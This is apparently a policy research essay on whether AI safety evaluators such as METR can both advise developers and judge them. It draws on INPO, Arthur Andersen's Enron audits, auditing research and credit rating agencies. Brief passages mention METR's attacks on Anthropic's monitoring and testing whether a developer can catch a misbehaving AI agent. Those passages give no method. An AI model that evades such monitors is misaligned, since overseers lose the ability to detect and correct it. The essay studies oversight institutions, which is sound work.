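INPO has needed the regulator's power as well. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and sent more inspectors, but the company's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission concluded that an industry's self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no operating licence, so an evaluator has much less regulatory power to rely on if a developer ignores its private warnings.

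### Whether advising teaches the assessor anything

Auditing researchers call it "knowledge spillover" when what a firm learns on one job makes another job for the same client cheaper or better. An accountant who helped install a company's payroll system may already know where its records are weak. Conversely, an auditor who has checked the records may know which system to replace.

In *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984), Dan Simunic worked out how this should affect prices. If consulting makes an audit cheaper to carry out, each unit of audit work should cost the client less. The total bill could still rise, because the client might buy a more thorough audit. Simunic found that companies that bought consulting from their auditor paid higher audit fees than companies that did not. That is consistent with spillover, but a company may also hire consultants because its affairs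 are complicated, which would make its accounts harder to audit.

Davis, Ricchiute and Trompeter used an accounting firm's records of hours worked to study the work that audit fees paid for in *Audit Effort, Audit Fees, and the Provision of Nonaudit Services to Audit Clients* (1993). Clients that bought more consulting paid higher audit fees, but their audits also took more hours. They found no sign that consulting had saved the auditors any labour.

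Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan later tested this in *Evidence on the Joint Determination of Audit and Non-Audit Fees* (2003), using the fees that US companies had begun to disclose. When they analysed audit fees alone, companies that paid higher consulting fees also tended to pay higher audit fees, as in earlier research. When they estimated both fees together and allowed each to influence the other, the link disappeared.

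The fee evidence for spillover is therefore weak. Fees also measure what an audit costs, not how many errors it catches, so other researchers have directly studied how consulting income relates to audit quality.

Spillover may matter more in AI, where an outsider often starts out knowing little about a developer's internal systems. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, for example, informed its public risk report. But an evaluator can also learn by assessing the same company repeatedly. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research in its February 2026 risk report and again in its August report. By the second review it knew the argument's history, most of which it would have known without suggesting any changes. Some of the apparent benefit of advising may therefore come from access and time.

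### Fixing the test before the release

An early private warning is most useful when a company can't undo its decision, as with OpenAI's release of its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or revoke access after release.

OpenAI ran fine-tuning experiments to learn whether a malicious user could bring the larger model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats biological or cyber risks as serious. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the methods. They received a draft of the methodology paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the authors. METR also read transcripts from a trial run on an earlier model. An assessor who tested only the finished product would not have had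 this access.

OpenAI required the recommendations to concern the tests, bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| What METR urged | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and ran all the models again |
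| Fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing effort at test time | Added plots, though METR counted them for only one evaluation |
| State what money, skills and data the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker in the published paper |
| Separate refusals from real inability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
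| Explain what makes a model "High" capability and why ProtocolQA counts | Explained the value of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. An error in it could have changed how OpenAI classified a model. Correcting the test lowered scores, while the extra training gave the model a better chance of raising them, so METR's advice did not simply push towards a more alarming result.

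According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. Across all reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked urgent.

OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent ones, without identifying who had made them:

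- It did not repeat every test with a method that generates several answers and picks the best, because it expected little extra gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, although a reviewer had objected that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that no other test gave the same signal.
- It did not run a comparison that adjusted for refusals by its closed models, because those models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions.

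These are ordinary technical disagreements. OpenAI's handling of the partly addressed recommendation is more troubling, because outsiders needed OpenAI's criteria to judge its conclusion. OpenAI first told METR that it decided through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore help improve the measurements without knowing what result would have counted as dangerous.

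### Whether the adviser should also give the verdict

INPO and the gpt-oss review are good evidence that advice has value, but neither involved an adviser telling the public whether something was safe. INPO keeps its ratings private, and the public relies on the NRC. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that gpt-oss did not reach High capability. METR published an account of its recommendations eleven weeks after the release, and OpenAI had to approve the text.

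If staff are frank with an adviser because the conversation is private, they could be less willing to volunteer embarrassing information when they know the adviser will also publish a report. The argument from frankness therefore supports having a confidential adviser, but it may count against asking that adviser to publish a verdict.

INPO itself separates help from judgement in one area, the accreditation of plants' training programmes. Its staff both help plants prepare and take part in the inspections, but a separate board makes the decision. No more than two of that board's five sitting members may come from utilities.

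The US Navy comes closer to combining the two. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, it created a safety programme, SUBSAFE, whose audits are meant to be constructive learning experiences. The authority that runs SUBSAFE also enforces compliance. When the oil spill commission reported, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the programme. Between 1915 and 1963, it had lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. But SUBSAFE's auditors report within the Navy, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule do not control them. An AI evaluator has to convince outsiders and needs access from the company it is judging.

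Early warning doesn't require a consulting relationship either. An evaluator can send its findings to the company before publishing them and leave the company to design the repair. An evaluator that also designs the repair may later have to assess its own work.

Knowledge spillover is a better reason to let one organisation do both jobs, because a second team would lack some of what the adviser had learned. The NRC partly solved this problem in 1990, when it required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. The inspectors could not take copies or use the evaluations as grounds for regulatory action, but they still learned where to look, and INPO kept its promise of confidentiality.

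Using separate organisations for advice and assessment has drawbacks. A second team takes more of the developer's time and gives more people access to the developer's secrets, and few people have the skills for either job. The oil spill commission saw the same shortage of expertise in other technically complex industries and considered it a reason for regulators to draw on the industry's own specialists. For now, this may justify letting some AI evaluators both advise and assess, but that reason will weaken as more people learn to do the work.

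## How consulting income affected financial auditors

Since 2001, listed US companies have had to publish how much they pay their auditor for the audit and how much for "non-audit services", such as consulting and tax work. Researchers have used these figures to test whether auditors are more lenient with companies that buy more from them.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them for investors, but the company pays for the audit. Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a company and another $2 million from giving it tax advice and other consulting. If the auditors insist on a correction that lowers the company's profit, its managers might replace the firm, which would then lose all $3 million. The managers could also keep the auditors and hire different consultants. This second threat may be more useful to the managers, because investors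 wonder why a company has dropped its auditor but rarely notice when it changes its tax adviser.

Losing a client hurts an audit firm less if the firm has plenty of other income. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) point out that, in economic theory, an auditor's temptation to favor a client depends on that client's share of the firm's total revenue. Public debate has mostly been about how much of a client's fees are for consulting. But a company could pay nine-tenths of its fees for consulting and still provide only a small part of a large firm's revenue.

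Auditors also have good reasons to object to bad accounts. If an audit firm approves false figures, investors may sue it, and other companies may no longer want its name on their accounts. Theory alone can't show whether these costs outweigh the fees.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen's consulting fees from Enron first exceeded its audit fees in 1999.

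Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing, checking the company's controls on behalf of its management. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee of Enron's board, thought the company benefited from having Andersen there every day and from its help designing complex transactions from the start. Another director, Lord Wakeham, worried that Andersen might be too close to management, but most of the board did not. Two experts who testified to the subcommittee called the integrated audit a "terrible idea" and a "horrible practice".

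Some of the transactions kept debts and losses out of Enron's published accounts. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran private funds called LJM that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. Entities called the Raptors were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but they were backed by Enron's own shares. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on LJM and another entity, Chewco, and about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors.

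In October 2001, Andersen decided that the method it had advocated for the Raptors broke accounting rules. The correction reduced shareholders' equity, the value of what Enron owned minus what it owed, by $1.2 billion. In November, Enron added Chewco and a related partnership to its accounts from 1997 onward. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, this cut Enron's reported profit for 1997 to 2000 by a total of $405 million and raised its reported debt by $561 million to $711 million in each of those years.

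In internal reviews in 1999 and 2000, Andersen put Enron in the "maximum" risk category. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, wrote in his notes for a February 1999 meeting with the audit committee that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices but that many of them "push limits". Andersen briefed the committee on high-risk accounting once or twice a year until 2001. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits, and remembered that Andersen usually expressed comfort with them. Andersen still gave investors a clean opinion every year.

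Fourteen senior Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and Enron's dependence on complicated deals to meet its financial targets, and decided to keep the client. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work. In August, after an Enron executive warned a contact at Andersen about the accounts, the firm again considered dropping Enron, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*.

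### Whether consulting caused the failure

The internal Andersen email about the February meeting is good evidence that senior partners knew about the risks of keeping Enron as a client and stayed, but weaker evidence that they stayed for the money. CNN Money (2002) reported that, according to the email, a "primary consideration" in keeping Enron was that fees could reach $100 million. That report supports the popular account, in which Andersen kept quiet to protect its consulting fees. But in the passages that the Senate subcommittee quoted, the partners' stated reason was that Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to serve Enron and manage its own risks.

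Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress that the fees had not compromised the firm's independence. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he added that Enron's $25 million audit fee was similar to what General Electric and Citigroup paid. Berardino had a strong motive to say this, but the comparison shows that Enron would have been a valuable client even if it had bought no consulting.

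Enron was also a small part of Andersen's business. Andersen billed $9.3 billion in 2001, according to CNN Money, and Enron's fees of $52 million the year before were less than 0.6 per cent of that. Enron's share of spending on consulting, about 52 per cent, was not unusually high either. Sustainability Reports' *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors* describes a study of 1,224 companies by the research group IRRC, in which 72 per cent of fees went to non-audit services. If a large share of consulting were enough to ruin an audit, many audits from this period should have been worse than Enron's.

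Enron's share of Andersen's total revenue may understate the pressure, though, because particular partners handled the account. Duncan had far more to lose than an Andersen partner in another city if Enron left.

There are other explanations for the failure. Berardino told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2001 that Andersen had not received critical information about Chewco. The rules allowed Enron to leave Chewco out of its accounts only if outsiders supplied at least 3 per cent of Chewco's capital. An outside investor appeared to have supplied this, but the money didn't count because a different part of Enron had made a side arrangement with that investor. Berardino did not know whether anyone had hidden this deliberately. He admitted that Andersen had made an error of judgement on another matter, but denied that it had caused the collapse.

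The rules were also permissive. Robert Herdman, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told the same House of Representatives hearing that he did not think anything prohibited a firm from auditing an entity it had helped set up. The Senate subcommittee put much of the blame on Enron's directors, who had approved Fastow's funds and accepted high-risk accounting.

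Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents, not with selling consulting, according to a May 2002 SEC paper in the SEC Historical Society's archive. The case put the firm out of business, although the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Andersen had already stopped accepting new internal audit work and some computer-systems projects from listed US companies it audited, according to CRN's *Andersen Makes Initial Move To Separate Audit From Consulting*.

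Consulting gave Andersen more income to lose by objecting, and the advisory work gave it a stake in transactions that it later had to audit. But nobody can know whether Andersen would have refused to approve the accounts if it had earned only its $25 million audit fee. To find out whether consulting generally affects auditors, researchers have to compare many companies.

### Whether auditors let companies improve their earnings

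A company usually records a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays the following year. Accountants call the resulting differences between profit and cash "accruals". Managers have to estimate some of them, for example by guessing how many customers will never pay, so they can raise or lower this year's profit by changing their guesses. Researchers predict what a company's accruals would normally be and call the remainder "discretionary". If the remainder is large, managers may have manipulated the profit, or the company may have had an unusual year.

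Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used this measure to study the newly published fees. They took the fees from proxy statements filed between 5 February and 15 June 2001, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them slightly, as one would expect if managers adjusted the figures to reach the target. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to match or slightly beat forecasts.

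One would expect that pattern if consulting income weakens auditors. But in the working-paper version, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) reported that companies buying more non-audit services were no more likely to reach other earnings targets.

Investors also seemed to dislike auditors' consulting work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with higher non-audit fees tended to lose a little share value on the day they disclosed them. The researchers considered this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a greater risk of a poor audit.

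Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged almost all of the findings of Frankel and colleagues. They adjusted discretionary accruals for each company's performance, because a company with very good or very bad results can have unusual accruals without any manipulation. Such a company may also need more advice, so consulting could appear to be linked to manipulation when there was none. After the adjustment, their results on accruals differed from those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no statistically significant link between auditors' fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and their test of share prices gave a different result.

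The first result therefore depended heavily on how the researchers estimated normal accruals, so the 2002 paper alone is not proof of harm. This doesn't prove that auditors were strict with their consulting clients either, because accruals are an indirect measure and small amounts of leniency could easily go undetected.

### Warnings of failure and corrected accounts

Auditors have to warn investors when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. Managers dread this "going-concern" opinion because lenders and suppliers may react in ways that make failure more likely. An auditor that wanted to protect its consulting fees would therefore have a strong reason not to issue one.

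DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit, audit or total fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might go out of business. The result held when they looked only at the part of the fee that a company's characteristics did not explain, and when they allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other. They argued that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain from pleasing a client.

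*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* supports this conclusion with a sample of manufacturers in financial trouble. It also accounts for whether a company had defaulted on its debts, how effective its audit committee was and what its managers planned to do. Non-audit fees again had no significant link with warnings, but companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive one. This counts against the idea that auditors are simply more lenient with the clients that pay them most.

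In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services gave distressed clients fewer going-concern warnings. This result alone doesn't show whether the auditors were protecting their income or had learned enough from their other work to know which companies would survive.

Restatements avoid some of this ambiguity, because a company that restates its accounts admits that the original figures were wrong. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz compared companies that restated accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. They had fee data for each kind of service, so they could test which kinds were associated with restatements.

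| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements |
|---|---|
| Designing and installing financial computer systems | No significant positive link |
| Internal auditing | No significant positive link |
| Tax services | Companies that paid more had fewer restatements |
| Other, unspecified services | Some evidence that companies that paid more had more restatements |

Kinney and colleagues note that the significant links came mainly from larger companies. They suggest that companies may gain from buying tax services from their auditor. A tax adviser has to work through much of the same financial information as an auditor and might notice mistakes in it.

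Internal auditing was one of the most criticised parts of Andersen's work for Enron, but in this sample it was not significantly associated with more restatements. "Unspecified" services were associated with more restatements, but this category is the hardest to interpret because it could include almost anything. Restatements are also an incomplete measure of errors, since they include only those that someone eventually found and corrected.

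### Sales that the auditor hopes to make

Most of these studies compared auditors by how much they already earned from consulting. Causholli, Chambers and Payne thought this might be the wrong comparison, because a client that buys almost no consulting could become a larger source of new income than one that already buys a great deal. Before 2002, accounting firms pressed their partners to sell more non-audit services to the companies they audited, so a partner might have been especially keen to please a client that was buying few of them.

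*Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014) examined clients that bought relatively few non-audit services from their auditor at first and more later. It concluded that auditors could become less independent, and their audits worse, before those later sales took place. *Does Selling Non-Audit Services Impair Auditor Independence?* (2015), a short article about the study, presents the potential for new revenue as the main danger. This would explain why researchers who looked only at current fees so often found no effect.

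Researchers can see what a company bought later but not what its auditor expected at the time. A company planning a big expansion might use aggressive accounting this year and need more consultants next year, even if its auditor never considered future sales. Still, the result fits how people behave in other businesses, where salespeople often work hardest for customers they have yet to win. In *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, Causholli and colleagues advised regulators to look at the relationship over several years and at how accounting firms pay their partners, since a partner whose pay depends on growth has a personal reason to give way to the client.

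### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure audit quality. Going-concern opinions apply only to companies in trouble, restatements depend on someone discovering an error, and accruals depend on a model of what is normal. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that some earlier researchers found no effect because their measures were too weak to detect one. All three measures also come from the published results of an audit, so they may miss a lenient auditor that plans its work in a way that avoids finding problems it would otherwise have to suppress.

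Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, measured quality more directly, using internal assessments of how well auditors had done their work. They found no average link between non-audit fees and quality across the whole sample. Among private companies, however, the quality of the audit process seemed to decline as non-audit fees rose, according to the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*. Private companies have no public shareholders, so their auditors may worry less about lawsuits and bad publicity. If so, the result fits the explanation that DeFond and colleagues gave for their own findings.

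Companies also choose how much consulting to buy from their auditor, which makes its effect hard to isolate. As in the studies of audit fees, companies with complicated affairs may need more advice and also be harder to audit. Companies with careful directors may avoid buying consulting from their auditor, and those directors probably insist on better accounts anyway. Both patterns would make consulting look harmful even if it had no effect. Knowledge spillover could create the opposite pattern and hide some real harm.

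Statistical corrections for these problems can change the answer. In *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, Biswas, Griffin and Lont used a more elaborate model and grouped companies to reduce measurement error. They found that higher non-audit fees led to fewer going-concern opinions around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that restricted auditors' consulting. Restatements were also higher around then. DeFond and colleagues had found no effect on going-concern opinions in almost the same period. The newer method may have detected an effect that the older one missed, but those years were also exceptional because Andersen had just collapsed, and auditors and companies across the country were re-examining their accounts.

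*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a review of 40 years of research, finds "no smoking gun evidence" linking non-audit services to failed audits. But it also reports that these services can make auditors appear less independent, and that companies paying their auditors large fees for these services have significantly lower share prices. Investors may have overestimated the danger, or they may have noticed a risk too rare to show up in studies of audit failures.

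Overall, the studies give little support to the claim that consulting fees routinely corrupted auditors. They are compatible with occasional serious harm, particularly when an auditor hoped to sell more consulting or had little to fear from being caught. There is stronger evidence that consulting makes outsiders trust an audit less.

### What carries over to evaluators who take no fees

An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money cannot lose consulting income when it publishes a harsh finding, so it lacks the financial tie that nearly all of these researchers measured. The accounting evidence applies more directly to evaluators that developers pay, such as Accenture, especially if they also sell other services to the same company.

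The finding about future sales is harder for unpaid evaluators to dismiss. An evaluator with three weeks of access may hope for three months next time, and the developer will decide after seeing the first report. A new evaluator with limited access is in a similar position to an auditor whose client has bought little consulting so far, and could feel more pressure than an established evaluator. Nobody has tested this in AI, and the accounting evidence comes mainly from one study, so it is still a possibility to investigate.

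Evaluators also depend on far fewer companies than accounting firms do. Enron supplied less than 0.6 per cent of Andersen's revenue. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, so if one had refused to take part again, METR would have lost a quarter of the companies in its study. By the standard that Ghosh and colleagues take from economic theory, each developer matters more to METR than Enron did to Andersen, although METR would lose access rather than income.

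The reassuring studies may not apply to AI evaluators either. DeFond and colleagues thought that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. When Enron went bankrupt, analysts immediately expected its shareholders to sue Andersen. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but they rarely issue a formal opinion that investors or the public could sue over. If DeFond and colleagues were right, evaluators might be easier to influence than auditors because they have less to fear.

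A ban on advice could also lead some developers to choose weaker evaluators. *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?* (Friedman and Mahieux, 2021) models accounting firms that compete to sell both audits and consulting. In this model, when the companies that want more auditing also want more consulting, banning firms from selling both to the same client makes them invest more in the quality of their audits. Average audit quality can still fall, because some companies switch to a lower-quality auditor. Developers also choose their evaluators, and a developer that valued advice might leave a strict evaluator that had stopped giving it.

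It will also be much harder to find out whether exchanging advice for access affects AI evaluators. Researchers could study auditors because companies published the fees they paid and some of those companies later failed or corrected their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which would provide part of the same data. But an evaluator that takes no fees would have almost nothing to disclose. Researchers would also need to know what advice it gave, what access it received afterwards and which of its conclusions later proved wrong.

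## How assessors come to judge their own advice

An assessor that takes no fee may still find it hard to criticise a plan it recommended. Suppose an assessor advises a developer to monitor its AI agents with a particular kind of software, and the developer installs it. A year later the assessor returns to judge whether the developer can catch a misbehaving agent. If the software works badly, the assessor has to report that its own recommendation was poor.

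An evaluator that assesses software it recommended faces what accountants call the self-review threat, even if it refuses the developer's money. It might notice a fault and play it down to protect its reputation. It might also honestly miss the fault, because it checks the software with the same reasoning behind its recommendation.

Credit rating agencies ran into this problem on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. They told banks what an investment needed to earn a top grade, then graded it. The banks also paid the agencies and could choose among them, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from self-review.

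### Ratings that the seller pays for

A rating agency grades bonds and similar investments by how likely investors are to get their money back. AAA is the safest grade, and anything from BBB- upward counts as "investment grade". US laws restrict how much banks, insurers and pension funds can invest in anything rated lower, so sellers work hard to get an investment-grade rating.

Before the crash of 1929, credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Since 1970 they have used the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compared this to a house sale in which the seller hires the appraiser for the buyer. The subcommittee studied the two largest US agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had both given AAA grades to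 investments built from home loans. From July 2007, they cut the vast majority of those grades to junk.

### How sellers built deals to pass

To create such an investment, a bank pools many mortgages and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, investors in the lowest tranche bear the losses until their investment is gone, and then investors in the next tranche up start to lose money. The top tranche can therefore be much safer than the mortgages.

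Suppose a hypothetical $100 million pool has a top tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $12 million and a bottom tranche of $8 million. If the pool loses $15 million, investors in the bottom tranche lose everything, those in the middle lose $7 million and those at the top lose nothing. Investors in the top tranche lose money only when the pool's losses pass $20 million.

Now suppose the agency will grade the top tranche AAA if it could survive a severe housing slump. The agency's model predicts that the pool would lose $24 million in such a slump, so the tranche fails. The bank asks why, and the analyst explains that the model predicts heavy losses in one overpriced city. The bank removes $10 million of mortgages from that city, which had a predicted loss of $5 million, and adds others with a predicted loss of $1 million. The pool's predicted loss falls to $20 million, the most the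 tranche can withstand, so the tranche passes.

| Stage | Predicted loss in a severe slump | Largest tranche that could earn AAA | Result for the $80 million tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | $24 million | $76 million | Fails by $4 million |
| After the bank swaps mortgages | $20 million | $80 million | Passes exactly |
| After the agency corrects its model | $28 million | $72 million | Fails by $8 million |

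The analyst's explanation made the deal safer if the new mortgages are safer. But the bank wants the most profitable mortgages that satisfy the model, so it will tend to find those whose risks the model underestimates. Perhaps the new borrowers never had to prove their income, and the model doesn't account for that. When the agency corrects the model, it can't lower the grade without admitting that the grade was wrong and that its own advice helped the bank get it.

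Real bankers often didn't need to ask. Many were building collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool other investments, including the lower tranches of mortgage deals, and divide the new pool into tranches. According to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, CDO designers could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely rating before they requested one. The Senate subcommittee found that analysts and bankers also often negotiated over how particular features of a deal would affect its ratings.

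In one such case, S&P's analysts worked towards the seller's target. In spring 2007 the bank UBS wanted ratings for a CDO called Vertical within ten days. One tranche was failing S&P's test for a BBB grade by a hundredth of a percentage point, and one analyst told colleagues that another analyst had tried "a lot of ways to have the model passed". A day later the analysts found a mistake in their calculations that had made the test too strict, and the tranche passed. S&P gave investment grades to eight of the nine tranches. In October Moody's, which had issued similar ratings, cut all but one to junk, and the CDO was liquidated in 2008. The correction may have been genuine, but the analysts were searching for errors because the deal was failing, and they would have had less reason to look for one that made the test too lenient.

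### Old ratings as evidence for new ones

The Senate subcommittee reports that both agencies' CDO models used the existing ratings of the mortgage investments inside a CDO and did not re-examine the investments themselves. If an agency had rated a mortgage deal too generously, the same mistake could therefore pass into its rating of a CDO without anyone trying to hide it.

The agencies also had to assume how likely mortgage investments were to fail together, since a CDO's top tranche is safe only if most of the pool survives. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told the subcommittee that S&P had set this likelihood at 40 out of 100. After the crisis he thought it should have been 80 or 90. An analyst who used 40 both to advise on a deal and to check it would have found nothing wrong.

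Small concessions made later criticism harder as well. A Moody's analyst complained in 2006 that the agency had accepted makeshift fixes from Credit Suisse "for this deal only", and that the bank had then asked for the same treatment on its next deal. To refuse, Moody's would have had to explain why it had accepted the fixes the first time.

### Why the agencies did not recheck their grades

In 2006 S&P and Moody's decided that their models for subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, had been too optimistic. In July S&P began to require 40 per cent more protection against losses, as in the invented example, where the cushion beneath the top tranche has to grow from $20 million to $28 million. Moody's raised its requirement by about 30 per cent. Both used the stricter models for new deals, but until the second half of 2007 neither applied them to the subprime investments it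 had already rated, although both were charging annual fees to keep those ratings up to date.

The agencies told the subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a model. The principle is reasonable, but many of the loans were less than a year old, and most borrowers had been paying while house prices were still rising. But an S&P manager gave other reasons in an internal email in October 2005, writing that the company lacked the staff and software to recheck old deals, and that changing many ratings at once could disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed to the subcommittee that these were the real reasons.

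The shortage of staff has nothing to do with self-review, since it would have delayed a newcomer too. The fear of disruption is more closely related to it, because S&P would have had to tell investors that it no longer stood by grades they had relied on. An agency with no ratings outstanding could have published lower grades without contradicting itself. But nobody gives embarrassment as the reason in the emails the subcommittee quotes, so they don't prove that S&P was protecting its reputation.

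Waiting made the eventual admission much larger. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage investments and 1,900 CDOs.

### Grades that went beyond the model

Credit rating agencies didn't always follow their models, because a committee of analysts set the final grades. Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the model results with the final grades for 916 CDOs, using one large agency's own data, and found that the agency often made the AAA tranche bigger than its main model allowed.

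According to the 2009 draft, the adjustment added AAA securities worth 12.1 per cent of the whole deal on average, and 84 per cent of adjustments were upward. The agency added the most to the CDOs that did worst in the model. For the worst fifth, the model would have allowed 42.6 per cent of the deal to be AAA, but the agency allowed 69.4 per cent. For the best fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

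An agency might have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a CDO having an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that these factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, so the committee's judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate.

This is strong evidence that the ratings were too generous, but it doesn't show why. The agency made these adjustments when it first rated each deal, before it had an earlier grade to defend. The adjustments could reflect a wish to please the bank, competition from other agencies, or sympathy with a design the analysts had spent weeks discussing. They still left the agency with more to retract once it began reviewing its ratings.

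### Indian agencies that also sold advice

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied what happens in India when a rating agency also sells other services to the companies it rates. Since 2010, Indian agencies have had to disclose which of these companies pay them for such services, which include risk management and management consulting. Many Indian companies have ratings from more than one agency, so Baghai and Becker could compare the grades that different agencies gave the same company in the same year.

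Agencies that sold a company other services graded it about 0.3 of a notch higher than agencies that did not (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). The agencies were grading the same company, so the gap can't be explained just by stronger companies buying more advice. The gap was about a full notch for companies near the grades that matter most to regulators and lenders, but Baghai and Becker urge caution about that figure because they selected those companies partly by their ratings.

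Companies that bought services defaulted more often in the following year than others with the same grade, by about one percentage point, when the average default rate was 3.8 per cent. This suggests that the higher grades were not deserved because of something reassuring the agency had learned while advising the companies. If they had been, the buyers should have defaulted no more often than the others. This comparison is weaker than the first because it compares different companies. About two-thirds of the purchases were by companies rated AAA or AA, none of which defaulted, so the difference comes from the remaining third.

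Baghai and Becker offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. The agencies may in effect have sold higher ratings, or companies may have learned from the agencies' consultants how to look safer in the agencies' rating models. The second would resemble what banks did with mortgage pools, and it could happen without any dishonesty by the agency.

Self-review is a less likely explanation, because separate subsidiaries usually sold the advice, and the analysts who set the grades were not judging their own work. An important exception is a service that agencies sell around the world, in which they tell a company what its rating would be if it carried out some plan, such as buying a competitor. Baghai and Becker note that the same analysts make these predictions and set the actual ratings. If the company goes ahead, the analysts have to decide whether their prediction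 was right. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then head of the agency Fitch, explained why it had held back from offering the service. After guaranteeing a company an AAA rating, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling a similar service the following year.

### Telling self-review from payment and shopping

Payment can influence a rating even when the agency gives no advice. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's an unusually high fee for rating a CDO, on the understanding that Moody's would work with the bank to find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of the fee.

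Banks could also shop for ratings by taking their deals to whichever agency offered the highest grade. A UBS banker warned S&P in 2006 that a stricter model might lead the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch. Some banks also shopped for analysts. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst who examined deals closely, testified that several banks had asked for a different analyst, and his former manager confirmed it.

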